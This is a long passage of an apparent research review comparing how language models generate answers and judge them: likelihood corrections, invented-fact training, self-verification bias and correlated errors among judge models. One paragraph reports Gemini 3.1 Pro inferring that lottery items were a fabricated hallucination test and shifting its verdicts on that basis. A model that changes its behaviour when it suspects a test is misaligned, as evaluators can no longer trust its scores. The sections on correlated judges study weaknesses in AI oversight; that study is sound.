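### Correcting scores without training

Rodriguez and colleagues tried two corrections. The first follows the theorem and subtracts the answer's log probability under a prompt for a wrong answer. The second subtracts the answer's log probability with no question in the prompt, which takes less compute and also penalizes common strings.

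They tested both on fixed sets of right and wrong answers to three kinds of task. IFEval gives writing instructions with checkable constraints, such as an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. HumanEval consists of short Python programming problems. The third task is to name members of a category, such as a kind of furniture. The table gives the generating mode's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones, and the correlation between its scores and the judge's.

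| Score | IFEval AUROC | IFEval correlation | HumanEval AUROC | HumanEval correlation | Categories AUROC | Categories correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw likelihood | 57.5 | 16.3 | 65.7 | 34.1 | 66.9 | 31.5 |
| Minus wrong-answer prompt | 64.5 | 25.3 | 71.1 | 38.5 | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Minus no-question probability | 81.0 | 44.0 | 72.9 | 22.4 | 77.7 | 50.0 |

The HumanEval figures are for Gemma-4-31B and the rest are for Gemma-2-9B. Correcting for frequency clearly helped on IFEval, where the correlation rose from 16.3 to 44.0 and AUROC from 57.5 to 81.0. For the email prompt, the raw scores ranked right answers below wrong ones more often than not, partly because the model gives short, generic emails high probability even when they don't follow the instructions.

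However, the large IFEval gain came from removing the question. Requesting a wrong answer, the correction that the theorem recommends, raised the correlation only to 25.3, perhaps because developers rarely train models to give wrong answers. Removing the question may also cancel more of the effect of length, which matters for emails and poems.

On HumanEval, the no-question correction raised AUROC from 65.7 to 72.9 but lowered the correlation from 34.1 to 22.4. The generating mode became better at telling right programs from wrong ones while agreeing less with the judge. The paper's summary of these results, that both corrections improve both measures on every task, is therefore too favorable.

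HumanEval was also an unusual test, because the researchers had put the variable names of every correct solution in capitals. Few programmers write this way, and the researchers did it to lower the raw likelihood of right answers. The HumanEval scores therefore probably exaggerate the effect of wording on ordinary code.

### Training with the correction

FLORA, the training method in the 2026 paper, works in the opposite direction from RankAlign. It takes two answers to the same question and trains the generating mode to rank them as the judge does, using a score corrected for frequency. The table compares the better of FLORA's two versions with the untrained model, with training on labeled answers alone, and with RankAlign. Each cell gives AUROC, then correlation.

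| Task and model | Untrained | Labels alone | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, Gemma-2-9B | 78.2 / 35.5 | 74.4 / 29.5 | 74.9 / 29.9 | 85.1 / 62.8 |
| IFEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 69.3 / 21.5 | 73.1 / 24.1 | 75.4 / 32.8 | 79.6 / 43.3 |
| HumanEval, Gemma-4-31B | 72.9 / 22.4 | 84.5 / 28.5 | 86.9 / 40.9 | 94.2 / 76.3 |
| HumanEval, Qwen-3.5-9B | 65.7 / 30.4 | 94.1 / 56.3 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 88.9 / 68.5 |
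| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 81.2 / 48.0 | 88.1 / 64.0 | 91.6 / 75.2 | 92.5 / 73.8 |
| Categories, Qwen-3.5-9B | 73.5 / 42.9 | 82.6 / 48.6 | 88.2 / 70.4 | 88.2 / 69.4 |

All the scores in this table include one of the two corrections. (The untrained IFEval scores for Gemma are lower than in the previous table, probably because this comparison uses only the 20 prompts held out from training.)

FLORA did best on IFEval and roughly matched RankAlign on categories. The correction seems to help, since leaving it out of training lowered AUROC by 6.6 points on IFEval and 1.6 on categories. The judge's accuracy mostly held steady or improved, so FLORA didn't create agreement by making the judge worse.

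The training used correctness labels, though, so it is hard to tell whether agreement caused the gains. FLORA raises the likelihood of answers labeled correct, trains the judge to match the labels, and drops any pair in which the judge's ranking contradicts a label. Dropping these pairs may remove many of the cases that would teach the generating mode the judge's mistakes, and it can't be done without labels.

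The HumanEval results call for caution for two more reasons. First, the largest jump in correlation, from 22.4 to 76.3, is measured from the correction that had lowered agreement, while the theorem's own correction had already reached 38.5 without training. Second, every correct program used capitalized variables, so a model could learn during training to prefer capitals. That might explain how Qwen, trained on labels alone, reached an AUROC of 94.1, 5 points above FLORA, with a correlation 12 points lower.

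All these results are about ranking a fixed set of answers. Rodriguez and colleagues did not show that FLORA improves the single answer a user would receive.

### A different kind of judge

The FLORA experiments covered tasks on which the judging mode was stronger, but it isn't always. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), an early study of the opposite pattern, compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of language tasks. On ten of them, at least one model did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking the right answer from a list. GPT-4 chose the right summary of an article every time when the wrong options were obviously off topic, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Because the study compared the models with people, it doesn't establish that GPT-4 judged worse than it generated.

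The theorem in Kalai and colleagues doesn't settle the matter in favor of judging, because its classifier is the generating mode itself rather than a model answering Yes or No. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of false ones, with |V| and |E| their sizes. The classifier calls a statement valid if the model's probability of generating it is above 1/|E|. The theorem then says

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

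where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the statements above the cut-off and their probability in the training distribution. Ordinary training on text tends to make δ small.

A model with no information about someone's birthday might assign each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the cut-off is 1/364. Every date falls just below it, and the classifier rejects them all. Half the test examples are valid, so the classifier is wrong half the time. Here δ is zero, so the bound on generation error is 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also about 99.7%.

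The proof treats statements above and below the cut-off separately. A false statement above the cut-off adds 1/(2|E|) to the classification error, because false statements make up half the test and are drawn evenly. But the model generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error. Below the cut-off, the classifier wrongly rejects every valid statement. The total probability the model gives to statements below the cut-off is within δ of what the training distribution gives them. Each valid statement there has probability at most 1/|E|, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, and the rest goes to false statements.

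The bound would be the same whether a prompted judge answered "Yes" to all 365 dates or rejected every wrong one. The two kinds of classifier can also differ widely in practice. In the 2026 study by Rodriguez and colleagues, raw likelihood separated right from wrong category members with an AUROC of 66.9, while the same model's judging mode reached 94.9. When Kalai and colleagues apply their theorem to arbitrary facts such as birthdays, they assume that each fact can be written in only one way, so the problem of wording does not arise.

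Another way to avoid the effect of wording is to have the model compare meanings. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four models answer 4,326 factual questions twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and declined to answer if they weren't. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" could count as a match even if their likelihoods differed greatly. The table shows percentages of questions. The percentages for wrong answers are calculated from the reported accuracy and a score that subtracts a point for each error.

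| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

For Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5, the check kept about 86% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.7. For Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio was about 1.4 because two-thirds of its wrong answers remained. Agreement in meaning was therefore evidence of truth for all three models, though much weaker evidence for Claude Opus 4.5. The wrong answers that remained were mostly ones on which the model agreed with itself, so no correction for wording would remove them.

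## Invented facts followed through training

In most of the experiments so far, nobody knew how often the tested facts had appeared in the models' training data. If a model gives a wrong answer but accepts the right one when shown it, the right answer may have appeared only once or twice, or it may have appeared often and been lost in later training. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre removed this uncertainty in *The Future of Facts* (2026) by training models on invented facts.

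### Facts that no model had read before

One of these facts is that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Neither the drug nor the disease exists, so a model that names the cure must have learned it from the researchers' sentences. It is harder to tell whether a model has seen a real fact. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training text strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, but counting those appearances requires access to the text and can miss unusual wordings.

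Davidson and colleagues had a language model invent 25 facts in each of six categories (medicine, science, politics, religion, society and societal bias) and write ten differently worded sentences for each fact. They then used these 1,500 sentences to train two sizes each of Gemma 3, Llama 3.2, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, one with 3 to 4 billion parameters and the other with 11 to 14 billion. All eight models could already follow instructions. The researchers trained each model on the sentences repeatedly and tested it after each pass, so the number of passes measures exposure.

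The researchers tested producing, accepting and rejecting an answer separately. To test the generating mode, they asked for the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease. To test acceptance, they gave the judging mode the same question with the answer "Hoibalbali" and asked whether the answer was correct, then whether it was incorrect. A model that always says "True" gets one of these wrong. To test rejection, they offered Hoibalbali as the cure for a real disease such as malaria. The models rejected such answers about as often after training as before, so they hadn't learned to accept Hoibalbali as the cure for every disease.

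I think these controls are incomplete, though. Malaria is a real disease that was already common in the models' training text, so a judge could reject the malaria answer and accept the trained one just because the two invented names came from the same batch of text. Offering Hoibalbali as the cure for a different invented disease would be a stricter test. Davidson and colleagues avoided such pairs because a claim about an imaginary drug and an imaginary disease is not clearly true or false.

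### Judging comes first and lasts longer

In all four families, at both sizes, the judging mode learned the facts before the generating mode did, though the generating mode caught up with enough further training. This order makes sense because the judging mode only has to recognize a link between two names it is given, while the generating mode has to write "Hoibalbali" from the question alone. The two accuracies aren't directly comparable, since guessing gets half the judging questions right and almost none of the generating ones. But the judging mode's accuracy also improved earlier, in addition to starting higher.

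For a while, then, a model accepts "Hoibalbali" but writes something else when asked for the cure. The two modes disagree because the model has had too little exposure to the fact. After enough exposure, it both writes and accepts the right answer. Agreement in this experiment is therefore a sign of how well the model has learned a fact. A popular misconception can also produce agreement when the facts are real, but it can't here because no text gives a false cure for the disease.

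Davidson and colleagues next trained the models on about 1,000 sentences of unrelated facts from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented answers gradually collapsed, while their ability to judge those answers declined much more slowly and then leveled off. So the same disagreement can also arise when a model has learned a fact well and then partly lost it, and testing the model once can't distinguish this from having seen the fact too few times.

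A model can fail to produce a fact even when it has learned the fact well and hasn't forgotten it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on identical statements about the capitals of fictional countries. Both completed "The capital of X is" correctly more than 99% of the time. But when the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", one copy never gave the right answer and the other gave it 97.7% of the time. The successful copy had earlier been trained on other facts in several formats. Training the failing copy four times as long didn't help.

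This suggests that judging might also come first because its prompt looks more like the training text. A judging prompt contains both invented names, as the training sentences did, but a question contains only one. This difference probably explains only part of the lag in generating, because the models in *The Future of Facts*, like the successful copy, had already had plenty of practice at answering questions.

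### Exposure counted in real training text

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) used real facts to try to measure how exposure affects self-judging. They wrote multiple-choice questions about people, places and other entities named in the public training text of the OLMo 2 models. The 32-billion-parameter model correctly judged its own answers 92% of the time for frequent entities and 67% of the time for entities that appeared only once.

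Those scores are weaker evidence that exposure improves self-judging than they appear, because a judge that accepted every answer would have scored about the same. The model's answers were right 92% of the time for frequent entities and 68% for rare ones. The 7-billion-parameter version shows the reverse pattern, judging correctly 25% of the time for frequent entities and 43% for rare ones. A judge that rejects most answers would produce this pattern, since it is right more often when more answers are wrong. Ye and colleagues concede that they didn't examine how the share of "correct" verdicts varied. Without the true and false acceptance rates, we can't tell from their figures whether exposure made the judge any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

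### Right answers that a model almost never writes

If models learn to recognize facts before they can produce them, there should be real facts that they recognize but can't yet produce. Gekhman and colleagues looked for such facts in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions, which asked who someone's spouse was, who made a product, which label released a record or who wrote a book. If the right answer wasn't among the samples, they added it.

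They then paired right and wrong answers to the same question and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. They scored the answers by their likelihood, by P(True), and with a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether an answer is correct. The classifier outperformed the best score based on output probabilities in every comparison, by 40% on average. Gekhman and colleagues call this difference hidden knowledge. It ranged from 14% for Llama-3-8B to 57% for Gemma-2-9B.

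For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. But for 9% of all questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong candidate even though it appeared in none of the samples. Counting only those questions where the right answer also had a likelihood below 1% lowers the figure to 7.2%. For a question about the Volvo B58, Gemma's classifier likewise ranked "Volvo Buses" above every wrong answer.

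The classifier differs from the judging mode because the researchers trained it on graded answers to other questions, whereas the judging mode uses only a prompt. P(True) beat likelihood in every setting, so the judging mode expressed some knowledge that the generating mode didn't, but neither expressed all of the model's knowledge.

Checking a model's samples can't recover these answers, because the judge can only choose among answers the generating mode writes. Answers built by taking the model's most likely token at each step were right 21.2% of the time on average. Accuracy rose to 23.7% when the classifier chose among the 1,000 samples. It rose to 32.0% when the right answer was added to any set of samples that lacked it, but this requires already knowing the answer.

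Larger models have the same problem with recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts. But without reasoning first, they could not reliably answer questions about roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. A page's popularity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited pages and could recall 63.3% of those it stored. For popular pages, it stored 99.5% and could recall 84.6% of those.

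The direction of the question also mattered. A model may be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at that club. When the models could pick from a list, these reversed questions were no harder than the original ones. This fits the idea that recognition is easier than recall, although picking from a list is also easier than judging a single answer on its own.

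### After a fact changes

Davidson and colleagues also changed some of the invented facts by training the models on sentences that gave new answers. The models switched to the new answers when generating. When judging, they accepted the new answers too, but could also go on accepting the old ones. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state.

Suppose the sentences now give a second drug as the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease. The model names the new drug and the judge accepts it, so the two modes agree. But the judge also accepts "Hoibalbali" when shown it. If it accepts each drug 90% of the time, t and f are both 0.9 for this pair of answers, and its acceptance gives no evidence about which drug is current. A test of agreement would miss this because it shows the judge only the answer the model generates.

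Part of the reason may be that raising the probability of one generated answer lowers the probability of the others, whereas raising the probability of "Yes" for one answer doesn't necessarily lower it for another. Nothing would then lower the probability of "Yes" for Hoibalbali unless the model had also learned that the disease has only one cure.

Training a model on a changed fact doesn't always update its generating mode either. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with LoRA, a common training method, and then asked it reworded questions. The model still gave the outdated answer about 10% of the time on one benchmark and 7% on another. If its judging mode also accepted outdated answers, as the judges in *The Future of Facts* did, the two modes would agree on information that is no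 longer true.

### Share prices, scores, lottery numbers and songs

To see whether the same patterns occur outside the laboratory, Davidson and colleagues tested models from the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, which newer models have since replaced. They couldn't count how often these models had read a fact, so they chose subjects that get different amounts of news coverage:

- closing values of the S&P 500, an index of American share prices
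- final scores of NBA basketball games
- winning numbers in the Mega Millions lottery
- songs at a given rank in the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly music chart

For each subject, the models had to state the fact and judge a true and a false version of it. The false versions were close to the truth, such as a share index off by up to 2% or a basketball score off by up to 10 points, which makes them a harder test of rejection than the Hoibalbali and malaria example.

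GPT 5.4 gave the right score for 50% of the NBA games from 2013. It accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones, so t/f was 0.80/0.12, or about 6.7. The sample for that year was only 50 games, so these figures are uncertain by several points.

Suppose two people disagree about the score of one of these games, and one of them is right. If asked for the score, GPT 5.4 answers correctly about half the time. If it instead judges each person's score separately, and its two verdicts are independent, it accepts only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong one 2%, both 10%, and neither 18%. Judging is therefore much more useful here than generating, provided that somebody has already proposed the right score. The model's acceptance of a score it generated itself is probably weaker evidence, because the false scores in this test were random changes rather than the model's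 own errors.

The music charts gave a partial test of the multi-verse state, because songs change rank every week. Some false claims used a random song from the top ten, and others used the song that had held the same rank in a nearby week. After adjusting for the year and the distance in weeks, the odds of rejecting a claim that used a nearby week's song were about 42% lower for GPT 5.4 and about 37% lower for Gemini 3 Flash than the odds of rejecting one that used a random song. The effect was largest for songs from one week before or after.

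Davidson and colleagues interpret this as the multi-verse state occurring in widely used models. But last week's chart is still correct for last week, so these models may only be confusing dates, not keeping an old answer after learning a new one. Gemini 3 Flash's errors support this simpler reading, because it confused songs from later weeks about as readily as songs from earlier ones. GPT 5.4 made more errors with earlier weeks, which fits the multi-verse reading better.

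Agreement between models from different companies was also weaker evidence than it seems. On share prices, where both families were usually accurate, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash wrongly rejected the same true statements 2.3 times as often as they would by chance, and wrongly accepted the same false ones 3.3 times as often. Some of this overlap may come from dates that are harder for every model.

### Smaller models and longer reasoning

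Both companies also sell smaller versions of these models, made by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Davidson and colleagues tested three sizes from each family at low and medium reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model writes before it answers. The table gives averages over share prices, basketball and the lottery, in percent, with low effort first and medium second. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

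| Model | Facts generated | True statements accepted | False statements accepted | t/f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45 / 45 | 82 / 90 | 36 / 39 | 2.3 / 2.3 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 30 / 31 | 71 / 91 | 46 / 57 | 1.5 / 1.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Nano | 0 / 0 | 49 / 69 | 71 / 83 | 0.7 / 0.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 / 64 | 82 / 86 | 17 / 16 | 4.8 / 5.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 / 62 | 89 / 90 | 25 / 23 | 3.6 / 3.9 |
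| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 35 / 35 | 78 / 63 | 44 / 37 | 1.8 / 1.7 |

Distillation widened the gap in accuracy between the two modes, because the smaller models lost more of their ability to generate facts than to judge them. The smaller models were still less useful as judges, because the ratio t/f fell as models got smaller in both families. Taken at face value, GPT 5.4 Nano's approval even counts slightly against a statement, though Davidson and colleagues describe its verdicts as random. Some of Nano's failures to generate were refusals, which may reflect how OpenAI trained it rather than what it had learned. No model refused to give a verdict, so Nano still judged facts that it had declined to state.

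More reasoning effort didn't increase the number of facts the models generated, but it did change how often some of them accepted statements as true. GPT 5.4 Mini accepted 91% of true statements at medium effort, up from 71%, and 57% of false ones, up from 46%. The ratio of these two rates, t/f, barely changed, so an acceptance was about as strong a sign that a statement was true as before.

Reasoning can still help models recall facts. Davidson and colleagues compared low reasoning effort with medium. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared reasoning with no reasoning and found that it consistently helped, even on questions that need only one fact. Some of the benefit seems to come from the extra computation alone. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2%,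 compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Calderon and colleagues found that models designed to reason could use reasoning to recall 40 to 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly.

Prompting a model to reason may improve recall only slightly if the model already reasons. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), telling such a model to think step by step raised recall by only about one percentage point. The subject matter also differs, and a model that has never learned a set of lottery numbers may have little to retrieve by reasoning.

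### Late training and suspected tests

Davidson and colleagues taught models the invented facts after the models' main training, using short sentences that stated each fact directly. Ordinary training text is messier, and a model may need to see a fact more often to learn it. According to *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), models rarely learn facts that appear eight times or fewer in pretraining, and recall improves mostly between about 10 and 100 exposures. Davidson and colleagues suspect that their clean sentences made the gap between the modes look smaller than it is in practice. They didn't test this in pretraining, so the number of passes each mode took to learn a fact shouldn't be applied to other models.

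The experiments also used only facts that a model can recall in a single step. To say where a drug's inventor was born, a model would have to combine two facts, and it could answer wrongly because it failed to recall either one or combined them badly. Judging and generating might improve in a different order on such questions.

Some verdicts on real facts may have depended on a model's inferences about the test. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro described one set of old lottery numbers as probably a fabricated test of hallucination. In another case, it reasoned that statements in prompts like this often match the historical record, so it treated the numbers as correct. A model that judges this way could score well or badly depending on how the researchers built the test, even if it had learned nothing about the lottery.

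## Whether models accept their own errors more readily

When a model checks its own work, the errors it encounters are ones it assigned enough probability to generate. *The Future of Facts* used randomly altered figures instead. If models accept their own errors more readily than artificial ones, tests with artificial errors will understate f, the false acceptance rate, for self-checking. Two studies measured f on models' own errors, one with text and one with medical images.

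### Judging itself, its family and other models

Lu and colleagues had 37 models answer questions from nine benchmarks, then judge their own and one another's answers. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families. The benchmarks included Sudoku, school mathematics and science exams. The judging prompt presented every answer as a student's, even when a model was judging its own.

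Their main measure is verifier gain, the amount by which accepted answers are more accurate than all answers. By the acceptance formula, it equals

gain = g(1 − g)(t − f) / (gt + (1 − g)f)

The gain shrinks as g approaches 1. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, checking adds 25 percentage points to the accuracy of a model that is right half the time, but only about 6 to that of one that is right 90% of the time.

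The main comparison covered the 21 models with training beyond text prediction. Those that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate judges overall. But they accepted more wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, and slightly fewer from other families. Gains were smallest when models judged themselves and largest when they judged other families. More accurate models gained no more from judging themselves than less accurate ones did.

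Strong models show small gains partly because they are usually right, which leaves little room for improvement. This doesn't affect f, which counts only wrong answers, but those wrong answers differ from model to model. A strong model's remaining errors are probably harder for any judge to spot, and Kadavath and colleagues had already found that judges of every size did worse on stronger models' answers. To show that a model is especially lenient towards its own errors, one has to compare how different judges treat the same errors.

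### Did the model already check its answer?

Lu and colleagues suggest another reason why strong models gain so little. Models trained to reason often check their work before they answer, so a second check may find few remaining errors. The researchers searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "mistake". These appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, but only 1 to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

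Suppose a model would make 40 errors in 100 answers, and a check catches half of them. If the model runs this check while answering and fixes what it catches, 20 errors remain. Running the same check again would accept all 20, because they have already passed it, so f would be 100%. The check would have raised g, the model's accuracy, but the verifier gain would not include that improvement.

Counting phrases doesn't measure how much those early checks accomplish, since a model can write "wait" without finding an error. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that 85 to 95% of rechecks during reasoning confirmed an earlier step. That weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a long solution can contain many rechecks and one correction may be enough to fix it.

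Reasoning also seems to make the remaining errors more repeatable. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in models without changing their weights. In all ten comparisons, two independently drawn wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on. One would expect this if reasoning removes random errors and leaves those the model makes every time. If so, a second check by the same model is least useful for the errors that remain.

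### The same errors shown to six judges

*Verification Mirage* made the comparison needed to distinguish a model's leniency towards its own errors from its leniency in general. Six small models that take both images and text, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters, answered questions about medical images from five datasets, then judged their own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

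They accepted most right answers too, so their acceptance was weak evidence that an answer was right. The table averages each model's results over the five datasets. The acceptance rates for right answers and the ratio t/f are calculated from the reported false acceptance rates and balanced accuracies. The last column compares how each judge treats its own errors with how it treats other models' errors.

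| Model | Own right answers accepted | Own wrong answers accepted | t/f | Odds ratio for own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70% | 56% | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 93% | 87% | 1.1 | 5.4 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 64% | 46% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 83% | 77% | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Lingshu-7B | 80% | 67% | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 97% | 92% | 1.1 | 4.4 |

Averaged over the six models, t/f is about 1.15. In a sample of 6,000 answers, the models were right 41% of the time. At that ratio, knowing that a model accepted an answer would raise the chance that the answer is right only to about 45%.

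For the last column, the researchers took 20,394 wrong answers and had all six models judge each one, without saying which model had written it. After adjusting for some judges being more lenient than others and some models' errors being more convincing to all judges, they found that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. If a judge accepts half of other models' errors, an odds ratio of 2.3 means it accepts 70% of its own comparable errors, and 8.5 means about 89%.

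A model might favor whatever it wrote, right or wrong. A test of this used 1,200 answers, half of them correct. Compared with other models' answers, judges accepted their own about 10 points more often when the answers were right and about 18 points more often when they were wrong. The extra 7 points suggest that the preference is stronger for errors. But judges already accept most right answers, which leaves less room for acceptance to rise, and the gap between the two preferences varied from 26 points for Gemma to −7 for Phi-4. None of the six models showed a significant difference on the odds scale, which is less affected by this limit. The evidence is therefore strong that these models favor their own errors, but weaker that they favor their errors more than their right answers.

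### Shared error or deference?

A model may accept its own wrong answer because it defers to any plausible answer it is shown, or because it makes the same mistake again and would have reached that answer without seeing it. Hiding the proposed answer helps to separate these explanations, because a model can't defer to an answer it hasn't seen.

When the researchers asked the question afresh, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a separate rescoring of the 1,503 wrong answers in this test, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. Most of the errors would therefore have occurred without any deference, as the shared-data argument would predict for mistakes learned in training.

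In at least one of the study's tests of fresh answers, the model always wrote its most likely token. A model that does this tends to give the same answer when asked the same question in the same way, which makes the repetition less surprising. A model that sampled its answers at random might repeat its errors less than 79% of the time.

Another test used a fresh answer from the model as the judge, accepting a proposed answer if the two were consistent. The false acceptance rate rose from 71% to about 90%, though it should have fallen if deference were the main problem. The model's fresh answer usually matched its proposed one, so this method accepted nearly everything, including about 95% of right answers. The ordinary judging prompt was slightly more informative about whether an answer was right.

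Deference still explains some of the acceptance. In 255 cases where Phi-4 had accepted an answer, the researchers showed it a different answer to the same question. It accepted both in 73% of cases. In the 68 cases where the two answers were a plain yes and no, it accepted both 63 times. A shared error can explain why a model accepts its own "yes", but not why it also accepts "no".

Medical images may be an unusually hard case. A model can check a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it and doing the arithmetic, but to check whether a scan shows a lesion in the left lung, it has to find the lesion, which is what it failed to do the first time. In a sample comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. The comparison doesn't show that medicine itself caused the difference, and these small models were wrong more often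 than right on the medical questions.

The judges may also have relied on how plausible an answer sounded. When the researchers replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset, 66% of the false acceptances remained, only slightly less than the 70% of true ones. Some replacement images probably showed the same finding, so the acceptances that remained could still have depended on the image.

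### Does another model cure the problem?

The obvious remedy is to have a different model check the answers. Lu and colleagues found larger gains when the judge and the generator came from different families, which supports this. They also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting each text to a list of numbers and comparing the lists. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own, and across families the gain fell as similarity rose. However, this measure also reflects shared style, and two accurate models will write similar solutions because both are right. Family names are also an imperfect guide to similarity, since the DeepSeek models in the study were versions of Qwen trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

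*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures the similarity of models in a way that corrects for their accuracy. If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure therefore counts only agreement beyond what chance would produce. It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models give each option.

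All nine judges tested gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B was right less often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% versus 51%). These marks cover both right and wrong answers, so they don't directly measure f, but they show that excluding a model from judging itself doesn't remove the bias.

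Kim and colleagues had a strong model judge others by checking whether their answers matched its own. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake, so f is the share of the other model's errors that the judge repeats. Judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge of this kind marks a right answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong. The strongest models therefore have no judge that avoids both problems.

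Better models may share more of their errors. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the comparison included only models from different developers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models. In that study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, picked the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

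Suppose two judges each err 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. When the first judge is wrong, the second is wrong too about 60% of the time. If the two judges agree, the chance that their verdict is right rises from 92% to about 95%. If their errors were independent, it would rise to more than 99%.

Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the benchmark. If a few percent of the labels are wrong, accurate judges will all appear to err on the same items, which could noticeably raise the correlation because they make so few errors overall. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels barely changed the result for their main group of weaker judges, but those judges made many more errors of their own. Adjusting for difficulty also left the correlation between the strong judges almost unchanged on this benchmark.

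Adding more judges has similar limits. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

This gives 1.4 for the three strong judges. Adding weaker models made the errors more varied, and a group of eleven judges counted as 3.8. But a majority vote of the eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone, so the added variety did not make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy.

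*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. Together, the nine were equivalent to about two independent judges. Their unanimous answers were still useful evidence, since they were right 90.9% of the time, but unanimous answers from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The correct label was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

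Using a different kind of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are cheaper, at grading work against written criteria. Their errors were correlated, though the study tested only two decision models. The coinciding errors of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on share prices fit the same pattern. A second model is usually a better check than the same model used again, but its agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

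### What makes a second look informative

Having a model check its own answers helps most when checking is a different task from answering. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on mathematics and logic puzzles than on factual questions. A completed Sudoku grid is easy to check because the model only has to look for repeated numbers in each row, column and box. But a model needs much the same knowledge to check who founded a company as it does to answer the question.

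Without such a shortcut, checking can make answers worse. In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models reviewed and revised their answers to materials science problems. The revisions improved 233 answers and made 342 worse, mostly because the models wrongly found fault with correct answers.

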